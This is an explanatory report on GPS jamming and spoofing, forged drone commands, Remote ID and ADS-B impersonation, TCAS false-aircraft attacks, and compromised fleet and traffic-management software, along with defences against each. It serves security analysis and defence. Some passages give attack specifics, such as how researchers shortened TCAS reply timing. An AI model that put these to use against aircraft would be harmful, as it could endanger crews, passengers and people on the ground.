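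Trials on phones and car-mounted receivers are an imperfect guide to how drones would behave. A drone above the rooftops has fewer obstacles between it and a transmitter, but its autopilot also constantly monitors onboard motion sensors. The trials also don't show how often an ordinary delivery flight would be diverted.

### Interference with airliners

Airliners provide much better data on how common interference has become. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more of spoofing. These counts depend on crews filing reports, but recorded flight data also shows an increase. The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern* (2025) gives IATA's estimate of 59 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022. Careen's late 2026 presentation, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted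 world*, put the rise in signal losses since 2023 at 60%.

Interference is concentrated around wars. Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 affected flights between January and April 2025 and traced the interference to Russian sites, including Kaliningrad and St Petersburg, according to a report summarised in GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, it affected more than 27% of flights in the region. Interference from the war in Ukraine has also diverted Ukrainian drones into NATO states.

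EASA listed 43 affected flight information regions, the blocks into which countries divide their airspace, for the week to 25 November 2026, from Warsaw to Yangon. The agency mostly infers interference from the position quality that aircraft broadcast. A region gets a high score when many aircraft that previously had good positions start reporting poor ones. This method detects jamming more readily than well-made spoofing, which can leave the reported quality high, so EASA also looks for physically impossible speeds between two reported positions.

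Recorded GPS interference fell in Latvia in 2026, against the general upward trend. The country's air traffic service recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to Nozare.lv's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). It then recorded 848 in the first ten months of 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same period of 2025. Some counts based on reports may also fall because EASA guidance lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety.

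New cases occurred well away from any front line in November 2026. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reports that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, describes a Finnair flight to Kuopio that broke off its approach, climbed, and landed safely from another direction. It was less clear who was responsible for interference over Stockholm. A Danish naval officer pointed mostly to Russia, while an analyst suspected a ship in the Baltic with its tracker switched off.

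A delivery drone would not receive much of the interference that reaches airliners from distant military sites, because radio at these frequencies travels roughly in straight lines. An airliner at 10,000 metres has a horizon about 360 kilometres away, but a drone at 90 metres has one only about 34 kilometres away over flat ground, and less among tall buildings. The drone is more exposed to small transmitters nearby, which are largely absent from the airliner figures. The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* describes how a truck driver accidentally disrupted a GPS system at Newark Airport in 2012 just by passing near it.

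GAO also found that the FAA lacks the tools to detect interference as it happens, which its officials blamed on budgets. The FAA can investigate only after someone reports a problem. Cheap receivers could fill part of this gap. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) presents a detector whose developers set its thresholds using data gathered at Stanford University, then checked it against live transmissions in Norway. A drone operator could place similar monitors along a fixed route and hold departures when one raised an alarm.

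### The New Mexico crash

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance flew into a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and both flight nurses died. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, reconstructs the flight from tracking data and radio calls. The aircraft, a twin-engined Beech C90, had left Roswell at about 11:52 p.m. on a clear but moonless night to collect a patient from Ruidoso.

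- **12:00:26** A controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot said that they were correcting it, that they had lost GPS and that they needed a heading.
- **12:01:17** The controller asked a supervisor to have the jamming stopped.
- **About 12:05** The supervisor contacted the military. The aircraft's position broadcasts, which had become patchy, returned to normal at 12:07:34.
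- **12:08:30** The crew, about 30 miles from the airport, repeated that they could see Ruidoso. The controller cleared them to approach by sight.
- **About 12:10** The supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The broadcasts became patchy again at 12:10:27.
- **12:15:26** The tracker on board recorded its last position. The aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains at about 9,950 feet, just below a radio station near the summit.

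The NTSB has not determined a cause. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls this the first report in which the investigators "held GPS jamming as a factor", but the preliminary report does not reach that conclusion. The crew lost GPS because of jamming, so they asked for a different approach. They then chose to fly by sight on a dark night, with mountains between them and the airport. Weak moonlight or a working terrain display might have changed the outcome. Investigators will have to determine in the final report how much each factor contributed.

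The crew's briefing also included a notice that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles of the test site at 10,000 feet. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) also reports that the crew had warning. The pilots' association AOPA had pressed the FAA since 2019 to reduce the effects of military jamming. As a stopgap, it advised pilots to ask controllers to "stop buzzer", according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. The controller did make that request, but more than six minutes passed before the position broadcasts returned to normal, which is longer than the entire four-minute London blood flight.

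Todd Humphreys, who leads the Texas laboratory and has taken part in tests at White Sands, offered a probable reason for the jamming. Some tests there involve spoofing, and the Army surrounds them with jammers so that the false signals can't mislead passing aircraft. If that is right, the Army judged that losing GPS is safer for an aircraft than receiving a false position. This is reasonable for an aircraft with a crew who can navigate by ground beacons and a controller watching on radar. Even so, one of three other aircraft that reported losing GPS that night had trouble identifying a beacon and needed more help. Small drones usually have no beacon receiver.

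Humphreys also said that certified aircraft receivers rely heavily on a single GPS frequency and use technology more than a decade old, because certification is slow. The accident data weakly suggests that the choice of receiver matters, because the separate flight tracker reported GPS positions throughout the flight while the aircraft's official broadcasts had large gaps. The investigators have not explained the difference, which could also be due to antenna placement or the way each device stores data.

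### Defences and their limits

**Signal authentication.** Galileo, the European satellite system, offers a free service called OSNMA, which adds a cryptographic tag to the navigation data. The satellite releases the key for checking each tag a little after the tag itself, so a forger cannot produce a valid tag in time. A receiver that checks the tags would reject most simple forgeries, as *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) acknowledges.

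However, the tag verifies who wrote the message, not when the signal arrived, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker can therefore record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it with a valid tag, and researchers have misled OSNMA receivers with replayed signals and manipulated time. Galileo's newer Signal Authentication Service is meant to protect the ranging signal itself, and developers can study it with the simulation platform *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026). Neither service protects GPS signals, so a receiver that uses both systems can still accept false GPS ranges. Authentication also does not prevent jamming.

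An array of antennas can help identify fake signals by measuring the direction each signal comes from, because real satellites are spread across the sky while an attacker's signals often come from one place. An array can also reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer. Sharifi and colleagues consider such arrays too bulky for small multirotor drones and say they use too much power, although an air taxi could carry one.

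A cheaper method, described in *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, tilts a single antenna and compares signal strengths at different angles. Tilting strengthens some real satellite signals and weakens others, whereas fake signals from one transmitter change together in an unnaturally regular pattern. The method needs no special hardware, and a drone already tilts its antenna when it banks. Reflections from buildings also change signal strengths, so the method needs testing in streets before anyone relies on it there.

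Several drones can act together as an antenna array. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) simulates software that compares the ranges and frequency shifts measured by different drones in a group. The comparison can reveal a nearby transmitter because its direction differs noticeably from drone to drone, while a satellite's does not. The strength of the evidence rises with the fourth power of the group's width, so a group 300 metres wide produces about 123 times as much as one 90 metres wide. Doubling the distance to the transmitter cuts the evidence to a quarter. The test also weakens when the visible satellites are bunched high overhead, as tends to happen among tall buildings. It requires a group of drones, and parcel drones normally fly alone.

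**Consistency checks.** A receiver that picks up more than four satellites has spare measurements, so a single false range will be inconsistent with the rest. The check fails if an attacker falsifies all the ranges consistently. Comparing positions within a group of drones has the same weakness. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines an attack that shifts every drone's position by the same amount, so the distances between them remain correct.

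That work also shows that software can catch a slow drift by checking many innovations together, because small errors in the same direction are suspicious even when each is acceptable on its own. The monitor's target false-alarm rate was 5% of clean flights. In testing it raised one false alarm in ten runs, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. At a rate of 10%, if one flight in 10,000 were under attack, a monitor that caught every attack would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and an operator would soon be tempted to ignore it.

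Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, detect slow drift in a different way. Their drone uses a neural network that continuously estimates how well the flight is likely to go, and the detector looks for a change in the pattern of those estimates. It raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than conventional detectors. But it requires a neural network that a drone on a fixed route may not otherwise have, and engineers would have to show that the network is reliable too.

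**Other sources of position.** The strongest check is a measurement that doesn't depend on satellites. A camera can track the ground or match it to stored images, and lidar can match the shapes of buildings to a map. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider both promising for eVTOLs. Terrain navigation compares the measured height above the ground with an elevation map. If visual tracking had an error of 1% of the distance flown, it would be off by 21 metres over the 2.1-kilometre London route, compared with 288 metres for the uncorrected accelerometer.

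The London route also shows the limits of these methods, because it follows the Thames. Open water has few fixed features for a camera to recognise and no hills for a terrain system to match. Darkness, fog and glare make camera images harder to use. Image matching also often relies on learned components, which attackers can try to deceive in other ways.

Mobile networks are another candidate for checking satellite positions, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) proposes using whatever other position sources are available. These sources may not be independent. The Guardian team saw the 2024 trials disturb the timing of mobile base stations and the databases that phones use to work out their location from nearby networks. In the team's own experiments, false network data shifted the backup position towards the same wrong place as the satellite signal.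 An event that defeats several supposedly independent protections at once is called a common-cause failure, and shared reliance on satellite timing is an easily overlooked cause.

Using more satellite frequencies helps against narrow interference, but the test schedule in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) includes jamming several bands at once. Careen wants governments to keep ground-based radio beacons until something equally robust exists. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *GNSS Interference Spills Into Civilian Aviation* (2025), Humphreys was not optimistic about a full replacement for GPS. He said that after years of research, nobody had found one that is cheap, available worldwide, accurate in timing and free of GPS's vulnerabilities. In their action plan of March 2026, EASA (2026) and Eurocontrol, which coordinates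 European air traffic, treat sturdier aircraft equipment as a longer-term goal and rely on monitoring and better procedures in the meantime.

A downward camera, decent motion sensors and a monitor on the ground are probably the most practical combination for a drone on a short fixed route. They fail for different reasons, and none requires a new satellite service. A busy operator would still have to find out how many false alarms the combination raises.

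### When a drone over a city can't trust its position

After a drone detects an attack, it still has to respond, and most of the usual emergency responses use the position that has just become unreliable. To return home, the drone needs to know where it is relative to home. To hover, it needs some reference to hold its place against the wind, which a downward camera can provide in good light. The remote supervisor can look at the video, but the supervisor's map shows the same wrong position as the aircraft. Climbing keeps the drone clear of buildings but brings it closer to helicopters.

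Landing immediately ends the uncertainty, but the drone may come down on a road or a person. Navigation determines how long the drone can wait before choosing a landing place. How software should make that choice is part of designing emergency systems.

After jamming, a drone still has its last good position and the time it was recorded, but after a slow spoofing attack it has no known good position, because its estimates may have been wrong for minutes before the alarm. Going back to an earlier estimate helps only if the software can determine when the drift began. Ghazanfari and colleagues list control systems that switch to a special mode when GPS disappears. Because the signal is still present during spoofing, a separate detector has to trigger the switch.

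Suppose the London drone loses a good signal while cruising, and its landing pad has a printed marker. From 90 metres up, a downward camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip of ground about 100 metres wide, so the drone must arrive within about 50 metres of the pad to see the marker. If the accelerometer bias of 0.01 metres per second squared is the only source of error, the position error reaches 50 metres after 100 seconds. In that time the drone covers nearly 1.7 kilometres at cruising speed, which would often be enough to finish the flight.

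The assumed bias is optimistic, though. If the estimated tilt of the aircraft is wrong by one degree, part of gravity appears as a sideways acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared. The position error then reaches 50 metres in about 24 seconds, after about 400 metres of flight. A drone without visual tracking would need a prepared landing site within that flight distance at every point along its route.

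## Radio links for control, identity and collision avoidance

A remote supervisor can help a drone that cannot determine its position only if the command link still works. Attackers can also target the radio messages that aircraft use to identify themselves and avoid collisions. Most small drones broadcast Remote ID, an electronic number plate that also gives the operator's location. Larger aircraft broadcast their positions by ADS-B and answer queries from each other's collision-avoidance systems.

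| Message | Who can read it | Who can forge it | Effect of blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link with no signing or encryption | Anyone in radio range | Anyone in radio range | The drone starts its lost-link routine |
| Command link with authenticated encryption | Holders of the key | Holders of the key | The same |
| Remote ID | Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver | Anyone nearby with a transmitter | Police and bystanders can't identify the drone |
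| ADS-B | Anyone in range, which can exceed 100 kilometres | Anyone with a suitable transmitter | The aircraft disappears from receivers that have no radar |
| Collision-avoidance replies | Anyone in range | Someone who can answer a query within microseconds | Nearby aircraft may get no warning |

### Forged orders on the command link

MAVLink, one of the most common formats for orders and status reports on the command link, began in hobby and university drones. Its designers kept it small so it would run on cheap processors and slow radios. Version 1 cannot check who sent a message. Version 2 can sign messages, but someone has to switch signing on, and Sharifi and colleagues report that uptake is limited.

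In March 2026 this default entered the public catalogues of software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 on one scale and 9.3 on another. Without signing, anyone who can reach the link can send any message, including one to open a command line on the drone's computer. The link is easy to reach over an open radio and much harder to reach over an encrypted one. CISA's advisory passes on a recommendation from PX4, an open-source autopilot project, to sign messages on every link except USB.

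The signature depends on a secret key that both ends hold:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key, message, link number, time)

SHA-256 is a standard function that converts any data into a fixed-length fingerprint. The receiver recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the message if the results differ. A forger without the key would have to guess among 2⁴⁸ values, about 281 trillion. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying them all would take almost 9,000 years. The timestamp prevents an attacker from resending a recorded "land" order, because the receiver rejects messages older than the last one it accepted. Signing adds 13 bytes, so a short status message grows from 21 bytes to 34.

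Anyone can still read a signed message. Encryption hides the contents, but it does not always prevent changes. Many ciphers combine the message with a secret stream of bits:

ciphertext = message ⊕ stream

The symbol ⊕ means that a 1 in the stream flips the matching bit of the message. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the decrypted message flips. An attacker who knows where the target height sits in the message can therefore change the height without being able to read the message. Authenticated encryption adds a check similar to a signature, and Ghazanfari and colleagues list it among the defences for air taxi command links.

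Researchers have broken into poorly protected links on real drones. Rodday's team found that one drone's Wi-Fi link used WEP, an encryption scheme with well-known flaws, and showed that an attacker could insert commands, according to a review by Sharifi and colleagues. At a drone-swarm competition sponsored by BAE Systems, testers compromised two consumer models, the Tello and the Parrot Bebop 2, by sending forged control packets or malformed connection requests that overloaded the processor.

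Encryption also takes processing time and battery power, which Sharifi and colleagues consider a real constraint on small drones. Encrypting a few short commands a second is probably less work than managing the keys. Someone who captures a drone may be able to extract its key, so each aircraft needs its own key, and the operator needs a way to cancel it. Some researchers derive keys from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, which are very hard to copy.

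Cellular links let an operator fly a drone far beyond radio range of its own ground station. The phone network checks the drone's SIM and normally encrypts the radio connection, but commands then pass through equipment the operator doesn't control. Ghazanfari and colleagues list compromised gateways, hijacked sessions and jamming during handovers between masts among the threats. The operator should therefore authenticate commands from its own server to the aircraft. A second link on an aviation band would help if the phone network failed, provided the two links don't share a weakness such as reliance on satellite timing.

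### Jamming and the lost-link routine

Encryption does not prevent jamming, because a receiver has to detect the bits before it can decrypt them. Many drones use the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands, which need no licence and are crowded with other devices. If a drone is 2 kilometres from its ground station and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times stronger than the station's in open air.

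Frequency hopping reduces this advantage. The drone and ground station jump between channels in an order that only they know, so a simple jammer has to spread its power across all of them. With 50 channels, the jammer in this example would still be twice as strong as the real signal on each one. Reactive jammers transmit only after they detect a real signal, which makes them harder to find.

When messages stop arriving, the autopilot follows a stored rule. It should first wait a few seconds, since handovers cause short gaps. At 60 kilometres an hour, the London hospital drone flies 83 metres in five seconds. After that, each option has a drawback:

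- **Hovering** gives the link time to recover but uses up the battery, and a jammer that stays put can hold the drone there.
- **Returning home** may take the drone out of the jammer's range, but after the halfway point it takes longer than finishing the flight.
- **Landing at once** puts the drone down roughly where the attacker chose to jam it, which suits a thief.
- **Finishing the flight** keeps the drone on a path that others expect, but the supervisor can't stop it if someone blocks the landing pad.

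On a short fixed route, finishing the flight is usually the best choice while the drone's position estimate is sound. An attacker who jams the command link and fakes the satellite signal at the same time makes all four options worse, because the drone is off course and the supervisor cannot see or correct the error.

The rule also has to work when a whole fleet follows it at once. If jamming makes 30 drones return to one depot together, the last to land may run short of charge.

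### Remote ID

Remote ID exists because a person looking up at a drone can't tell who is flying it. About once a second, the drone broadcasts its serial number or a temporary session number, its position, height and speed, the time, any emergency status, and the location of its control station. The broadcast normally uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which many phones can receive. Regulators generally discourage or prohibit ADS-B on small drones because thousands of them would crowd the frequency.

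The rules don't require Remote ID messages to carry proof of origin. An attacker can broadcast messages for drones that don't exist, copy another drone's identity, or record genuine messages and replay them. False messages could waste police time or hide a real intruder among dozens of fake ones. A less skilled offender could switch the transmitter off, so Remote ID mostly identifies people willing to follow the rules.

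The broadcasts mostly reduce the privacy of honest operators. Sharifi and colleagues cite research on using them to track both drones and their pilots. A hobbyist alone in a field reveals a live location to any thief or angry neighbour with a phone. A delivery company is less vulnerable because its depot is probably public knowledge, but its customers lose privacy, since someone with receivers around a neighbourhood could log which gardens a pharmacy's drones visit. Identities can also leak from company databases. In 2022, a breach at the manufacturer DJI exposed more than 80,000 drone IDs.

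Researchers have proposed several ways to give the public less information while still letting the authorities identify an operator. A²RID uses group signatures, which prove that a message came from a member of an approved group without publicly revealing which member sent it. SNELL encrypts only the pilot's location, which authorised recipients such as the police can decrypt. Other schemes add random errors to the coordinates, which makes the coordinates less useful for avoiding collisions.

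Sharifi and colleagues point out that these schemes do not prevent tracking from the flight data itself. If a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour changes its session number, its next message will come from about 17 metres further along the same path, so a listener can easily link the old and new numbers. No regulator has yet adopted a standard privacy scheme.

### How false aircraft appear

ADS-B messages are also plain text, so faking an identity takes little effort. Taipei Times (2026) reports at least 23 flights over the South China Sea since August 2025 in which a large Chinese military drone transmitted the registration numbers of other aircraft. Those aircraft included a sanctioned Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter. The disguise was incomplete because the flights still appeared under YILO4200, the call sign of a known Chinese drone. Analysts think China may be testing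 decoys for an invasion of Taiwan.

Collision-avoidance systems are harder to fool because they measure distance for themselves. Almost every airliner has the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. A modern transponder waits exactly 128 microseconds before it replies, so TCAS can calculate:

range = ½ × c × (round-trip time − 128 microseconds)

TCAS first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it orders them to climb or descend, typically when the closest approach is 15 to 35 seconds away. Pilots must obey immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

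An attacker must reply early to make a false aircraft seem closer than the attacker's transmitter. Replying a microsecond earlier reduces the measured range by 150 metres. Researchers failed for years to meet this timing requirement, although it was never meant as a security feature. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) found that TCAS had one of the widest gaps between its actual security and how secure aviation professionals thought it was.

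*On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) reports the first working radio attack on TCAS, the collision avoidance system. The researchers put the antennas of a certified Garmin TCAS unit in a shielded cage, fed the unit simulated flight data, and answered its queries with a software-controlled radio and a fast desktop computer. They assumed an attacker with about $10,000 of equipment. Their software could reply reliably after 100 microseconds, which left 28 to spare, so a transmitter up to 4.2 kilometres away could make a false aircraft appear right beside the target.

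In 200 trials with a false aircraft at a fixed close distance, traffic warnings appeared within 10 seconds and orders to climb or descend within 20 seconds. An airliner cruising at 950 kilometres an hour crosses 4.2 kilometres in about 16 seconds, and the researchers estimated the chance of triggering an order in that time at around 80%. In a separate attack, they imitated a ground station and sent the collision-avoidance unit a command to stop giving orders. This worked every time, and the effect lasts up to 240 seconds unless the attacker repeats the message.

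The cage contained no signals from other aircraft. An attacker outdoors would need a stronger transmitter, a receiver that could pick out one aircraft's queries among many, and that aircraft's precise position.

### What automated avoidance does with a false aircraft

Some airliners can already follow collision-avoidance (TCAS) instructions automatically, and an aircraft with no pilot would have to. An attacker who makes TCAS detect a false aircraft then has some control over the target's path. A false aircraft above the target makes it descend, and one below makes it climb.

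A slower aircraft gives the attacker more time. At 130 kilometres an hour, an EH216-S would take almost two minutes to cross the 4.2 kilometres that an airliner crosses in 16 seconds. But TCAS gives no climb or descend orders below about 1,000 feet, so low-flying aircraft need different logic. ACAS X, the next generation of collision-avoidance systems, includes a version for uncrewed aircraft and another for rotorcraft.

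ACAS X chooses its orders from tables that engineers calculated in advance from simulated encounters, assuming the incoming data would be genuine. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) tested the standardised code in simulation. According to Ghazanfari and colleagues, false aircraft triggered an order in about 44% of encounters, rising to nearly 79% between 2,350 and 13,300 feet above the ground. The average deviation was about 590 feet (180 metres). The London drone cruises at half that distance above the ground, so it could not descend that far, and a climb could take it up among helicopters.

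Automation may also lack a useful response to repeated false alarms. Many of the pilots tested by Smith and colleagues switched the system off. Software could do the same after a set number of alerts, but an attacker could then remove the protection by triggering that many.

### The Washington alerts

On 1 March 2025, TCAS alerts disrupted landings at Reagan Washington National Airport for three hours. Eight crews reported orders to descend, and two others received only traffic warnings. Three aircraft broke off their landings.

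*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the event from recorded radio calls and 110 public alert messages. Nearly every message put the intruder at 2,300 feet, and the median reported distance was 370 metres. Nobody saw it despite good visibility, and controllers had no radar return. If it had been a fixed object, circles drawn around the affected aircraft at the reported distances should have crossed at its position, but they had no common point. The researchers concluded that a ground transmitter had most likely been replying early, which falsified the distances.

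The intruder appeared in the alerts as an aircraft with an older transponder. These transponders reply after only 3 microseconds, so an attacker gains almost no time by skipping the wait. The researchers instead saved time by using a difference between the two types of query that older transponders answer, one for identity and one for altitude. Both begin with the same pulse, but the final pulse comes after 8 microseconds in the identity query and after 21 in the altitude query. If no pulse arrives at 8 microseconds, the attacker knows that the query is for altitude and can reply without waiting for the final pulse.

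The team built this attack on a programmable chip and tested it in a shielded enclosure with 3,079 identity queries and 3,022 altitude queries. It answered every altitude query and no identity queries. It saved an average of 12.85 microseconds, enough to shorten the measured range by 1.9 kilometres. The test shows that one ground transmitter could have caused the Washington alerts, but it does not identify an operator.

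The abstract of *Unknown Target* presents the event as evidence of a cyberattack, but an accident seems more likely. According to a congressional letter cited in the paper, an FAA analysis traced the interference to Secret Service counter-drone equipment. Shepardson, in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reports that the FAA and Senator Ted Cruz blamed tests by the Secret Service and the Navy. Cruz said the FAA had warned against using the frequency involved, according to Fortune (2025). Flying reports that the Secret Service denied testing drone systems in the area that day.

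### Checking a message against something else

Several ground receivers can check an ADS-B position by comparing when the message reaches each of them. If an aircraft reports a position 3 kilometres closer to one receiver than to another, its signal should reach the closer one 10 microseconds earlier. A false message from a transmitter midway between the two would reach both at once. The receivers need closely matched clocks, which often depend on satellite timing, so jamming the satellite signals could weaken this check too.

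An aircraft can make similar checks on its own. Longo and Strohmeier's team favour measuring the vertical angle of each reply, because a reply that reports a higher altitude than the aircraft's own should arrive from above. This would stop almost every attack from the ground meant to force a descent. They also suggest measuring the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion. At a closing speed of 100 metres a second, the shift is only about 360 hertz, and transponder frequencies can differ by far more than that, so the system would have to track how the frequency changes over time.

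Radar and cameras provide stronger evidence than radio messages because a false aircraft doesn't reflect radar or light. But failing to see an aircraft doesn't prove that the sky is empty, especially at night or in cloud. Ignoring a real aircraft could kill people, while dodging a false one usually causes only a delay. When the sensors give conflicting readings, a drone should probably make a small manoeuvre that is safe either way, such as slowing down within its surveyed corridor.

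Investigators can also use the alerts to find the transmitter. Longo and Ratto's team developed software that combines the reported bearings and distances from several aircraft. In simulated attacks of the kind suspected in Washington, its median error was 855 metres. Using the real data, it narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters, the second within 40 minutes of the first alert. However, the software estimated only a 33% probability that the transmitter was inside that area.

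### Open or authenticated broadcasts

Open broadcasts work because any receiver can use them. A glider pilot with a cheap receiver can see an airliner coming without registering or managing keys. Openness also makes public scrutiny possible, as with the Chinese drone flights and the Washington alerts. These are good reasons not to encrypt broadcasts, but they don't rule out signing them, because a signed message is still readable.

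Message length is one obstacle to adding digital signatures to ADS-B. A full ADS-B message has 112 bits, while a common modern signature has 512, and the frequency is already crowded. Aviation authorities would also have to issue keys to aircraft in every country, cancel stolen ones, and get updates to receivers that may have no internet connection.

Old equipment is the hardest problem because TCAS has to accept any correctly addressed message and will remain in service for decades. As long as receivers accept unsigned messages from old aircraft, an attacker can impersonate one. Rejecting those messages would hide real aircraft from those receivers. Researchers are discussing ways to fit extra data into existing messages, but for now cross-checks are more practical because each aircraft can adopt them separately.

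Remote ID is a better candidate for signatures because it is newer and drones are replaced more often than airliners. But a signature proves only that the sender holds a valid key, so a state that issues its own keys could give its military drones false identities.

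## Fleet software, traffic services and suppliers

An attacker who breaks into an operator's server can reach the whole fleet without going near an aircraft. Sharifi and colleagues divide what the ground sends to a drone into updates, which contain programs for the aircraft to run, and data loads, which contain information for those programs to use, such as maps, settings and routes. A malicious update can change anything the aircraft does. False data is harder to notice because the software still works as designed. For example, a drone given a false route will follow it accurately to the wrong destination.

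### How traffic services keep flights apart

Traffic service providers coordinate flights where several operators share the airspace, although an operator flying alone could plan every route with its own dispatch software. The Center for Internet Security's *Preparing Public Safety for a More Connected Airspace* (2026) predicts that American drone traffic will grow and become more complex as the FAA expands long-range flights and digital traffic management.

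Each provider knows its own customers' flights and has to find out about everyone else's. InterUSS, an open-source platform that the Linux Foundation maintains, handles this with a shared index called the Discovery and Synchronization Service. NASA (2024) published a note on its architecture because even well-informed experts often misunderstood one another about it. In outline, a provider approves a route in four steps:

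1. It describes the flight as a volume of air and a period of time.
2. It asks the index which other providers have flights there.
3. It fetches the details from those providers and looks for conflicts. Two flights conflict only if they overlap in place, height and time.
4. It registers its own flight, with version codes which show that it has seen everyone's current plans.

If another plan changes before the last step, the codes no longer match and the index rejects the entry. This protects against outdated information, but not against a provider that registers flights that don't exist.

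Several organisations can each run part of the index's database. *A Systematic Security Testing Approach for InterUSS-based environments* (Miranda, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parts elect a leader and copy changes to one another, so the service can survive the failure of one part. Copying doesn't protect against a false entry from a valid account, because every part stores the same entry.

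### How one break-in reaches many aircraft

A provider's server proves its identity to an authorisation server and receives a token, a short signed file that lists what the holder may do. Anyone who has a copy of an ordinary token can use it, so a thief could fill a busy corridor with invented flights or cancel real ones. Ghazanfari and colleagues warn that such an attack could ground an entire fleet. Hiding a real flight would be more dangerous, because another provider could then approve a route through its path, and only the aircraft's own sensors could prevent a collision.

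If tokens expire after an hour, a stolen one works for an hour at most, but a thief with the provider's underlying password or key can keep requesting new tokens until someone cancels that password or key. Miranda and colleagues therefore prefer to tie each token to a private key on the provider's server, so that a copied token fails without the key. They also want logs that nobody can edit, and databases and stored keys kept off the public internet. Complete isolation is often impossible because the database's parts belong to different organisations and have to connect to each other, so they recommend accepting connections only from approved addresses in those cases. They developed these tests on a local copy of InterUSS with simulated providers, so the tests don't measure how secure the live systems are.

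Signing each message also helps investigators identify the sender later. An encrypted connection protects data in transit, but the receiver may be unable to prove afterwards who sent it. A signature stays attached to the flight plan and provides that proof, a property NASA calls non-repudiation. FAA slides describe an initial set of signing requirements that the agency developed with NASA and industry.

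An attacker can add false map entries by breaking into the map supplier or through database injection, which means entering text that the database runs as a command. Every aircraft that loads the map then has the same error. Shrestha and colleagues list disabled no-fly zones and altered flight paths among the possible results. Such an attack is plausible, but Ghazanfari and colleagues found no public report of one on an eVTOL's navigation database.

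Software can catch crude changes by comparing each new map with the last trusted one. A new crane should appear on the map at once, because a false one usually causes only a detour. If a crane disappears, or a landing pad moves 40 metres, a person should confirm the change before it takes effect. An attacker could still stop flights by adding false obstacles, but would find it harder to send an aircraft into a building.

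Sharifi and colleagues recommend comparing data from several suppliers, but this won't reveal an error if the suppliers all bought the same faulty survey. The researchers also note that many small-drone systems treat any HTTPS address as secure. HTTPS helps confirm that the drone reached the named server, but the data on that server may still be wrong.

To protect software updates, the developer signs each one with a private key, and the aircraft uses the matching public key to reject altered files. The aircraft should also reject older versions, or an attacker could reinstall genuine software with a known flaw. Secure boot repeats the signature check whenever the aircraft starts, but many cheap drones lack the hardware for it.

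A valid signature shows who signed the code, but the code may still be malicious. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders inserted their code before the company signed its software. About 18,000 customers installed the compromised software. A drone maker can reduce this risk by having two teams separately build the program from the same source code, and releasing it only if the two builds match.

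### The same flaw in one aircraft and in 500

If a flaw gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bringing down any particular aircraft, the expected loss for a fleet of 500 is 500 × 0.001, or 0.5 aircraft a year. Because expected values add, this figure is the same whether attackers strike each aircraft separately or all of them at once. However, the chance of losing many aircraft in one year is much higher if they strike all at once.

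| | One aircraft | 500 aircraft, separate attacks | 500 aircraft, one shared attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a year without losses | 99.9% | 61% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing five or more in a year | None | About 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Typical spread (standard deviation) | 0.03 | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Largest plausible loss in a year | 1 | A handful | 500 |

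The spread of outcomes grows with the square root of the fleet's size when attacks are separate, but a shared attack makes both the spread and the worst case grow in direct proportion to fleet size.

A fleet with the shared flaw also has a better safety record until someone exploits the flaw. An operator facing separate attacks would have only an 8% chance of going five years without a loss, compared with 99.5% for an operator with the shared flaw. Five years without a loss is therefore almost no evidence that a fleet is free of such a flaw.

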